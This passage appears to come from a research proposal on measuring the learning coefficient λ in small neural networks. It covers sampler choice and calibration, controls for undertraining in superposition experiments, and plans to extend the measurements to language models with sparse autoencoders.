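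Using the behavioural loss rules out negative estimates, because w* minimises that loss on every batch. A run can still drift to a different solution, so we also have to check how far it has moved from w*.

The choice of sampler could bias the main comparison. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known values of λ. SGLD's estimates were accurate at less degenerate points but consistently too low at more degenerate ones, so it would exaggerate the kind of difference this experiment is designed to detect. RMSPropSGLD, a version that adapts the step size to each parameter, worked over a wider range of settings, but its estimates were too high at less degenerate points.

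No theory yet guarantees that either method works on such landscapes, so we should use both. Our network is also small enough for the No-U-Turn sampler, a slower method that *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) used to estimate λ.

Interacting free directions are difficult for any sampler. Cai tested an estimator based on the variance of the loss on the cross-shaped landscape L = u²v², where λ is ½. The estimate was 0.43, and the exact value at that setting (t = 10,000) is 0.42, so most of the gap between the estimate and ½ comes from the logarithm in the volume, not from sampling error. This gap shrinks so slowly that, by Cai's formula, reaching 0.49 would take a t of about 10⁴¹. We therefore have to compare estimates for such directions with the exact values at the same t, instead of with the limit.

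### Calibration on known solutions

The samplers should reproduce the exact λ values for the 5-gon, 5⁺-gon and 6-gon before they are used to measure anything new. These values also hold for the behavioural loss, because the free directions in those solutions leave every output unchanged. Chen and colleagues estimated λ at 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon, 0.9 higher than for the 6-gon, although the exact λ is the same for both. Two estimates can therefore differ by that much even when the exact values are equal.

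Cullen and colleagues provide a second set of exact values, for two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden neuron. For a typical solution, λ is half the number of hidden neurons times (inputs + outputs − 1), up to a limit set by the number of different functions the network can express. With 8 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 4 outputs, the network has 120 parameters and λ = 10 × 11/2 = 55. It has ten free directions, one for rescaling each hidden neuron. Larger examples would test whether the samplers stay accurate at about 2,000 parameters, the size of our network.

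### Controls

An undertrained network can appear to have superposition even when it has enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained toy models with 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition when each fired on 5% of inputs, and about 82% when each fired on 1%. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. At 1,500 steps, rare features had appeared in too few batches for the network to finish learning them.

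The same mistake would ruin our comparison between different values of p, because slow learning would look like an effect of sparsity. The number of training steps should therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/p. We should also train networks with 32 features and a width of 32 at every p, and check that the errors on rare features have levelled off. The training data should include enough examples in which both partners in a pair fire. With 30,000 batches of 1,000 inputs, partners with q = 0.00005 fire together about 1,500 times.

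Cai's work suggests another test of convergence. If w* is at a minimum of the loss, the estimates from the average loss and from its variance should roughly agree once we subtract batch noise from the variance. If w* is on a slope, the first estimate becomes negative and the second positive. In image classifiers trained for a single epoch, they were about −3,161 and 1,385. We have to run this test on the training loss, since any w* would pass it on the behavioural loss.

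We also need to compare networks with similar training losses per feature, because networks often have a higher estimated λ when they fit the data better. Otherwise, a poorly trained network with 96 features might seem to have preserved its free directions. If no close match exists, we should report the remaining difference in loss.

Finally, we need to count how many features each network computes, since Guo and colleagues' narrow models ignored some of theirs. The count should use the error on each output, because geometric scores can mislead. When Bal put 160 features into 20 dimensions, every feature scored about 0.08 on a standard measure, low enough to suggest that the network had dropped it. But their directions had an average squared length of 1.40, greater than that of a feature with its own dimension.

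### Carrying the result over to language models

In a language model we don't know the true features, so we can't set q directly. We could instead plant features by training small language models on ordinary text with invented words added, each followed by a particular continuation. We would choose how often each word appears and which words appear together, and could then repeat the experiment in a transformer.

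Researchers usually use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many rarely active directions, to estimate the features a model has learned from natural text. Its estimates of when a feature is active can be wrong, which would make q wrong too. In Bal's toy experiments, 22 features had directions that closely matched a direction in the autoencoder. In a well-trained autoencoder, two of the matched directions never became active when their feature was present, and in a poor one, 17 never did. We should therefore repeat the analysis of our small networks using only features estimated by an autoencoder, and check whether we get the same K.

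If it does, we can apply the first stage of the experiment to an existing language model without retraining it. We would collect passages in which only one of two features is active and passages in which both are, and measure the log volume as we change the proportion of each kind. Passages with both features may differ in other ways, so we would need control passages of similar length and subject. Braun and colleagues note that their parameter decomposition finds subsets of the data on which a direction is free, without anyone specifying the subsets in advance. We could use it to choose which passages to compare.

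Sampling all the weights of a large model would be difficult, but we could vary the weights of one component at a time. Hitchcock and Hoogland did this for single attention heads in a four-layer language model. Their estimates of λ were consistent over training with RMSPropSGLD but not with SGLD, though nobody knows the exact λ of those heads.
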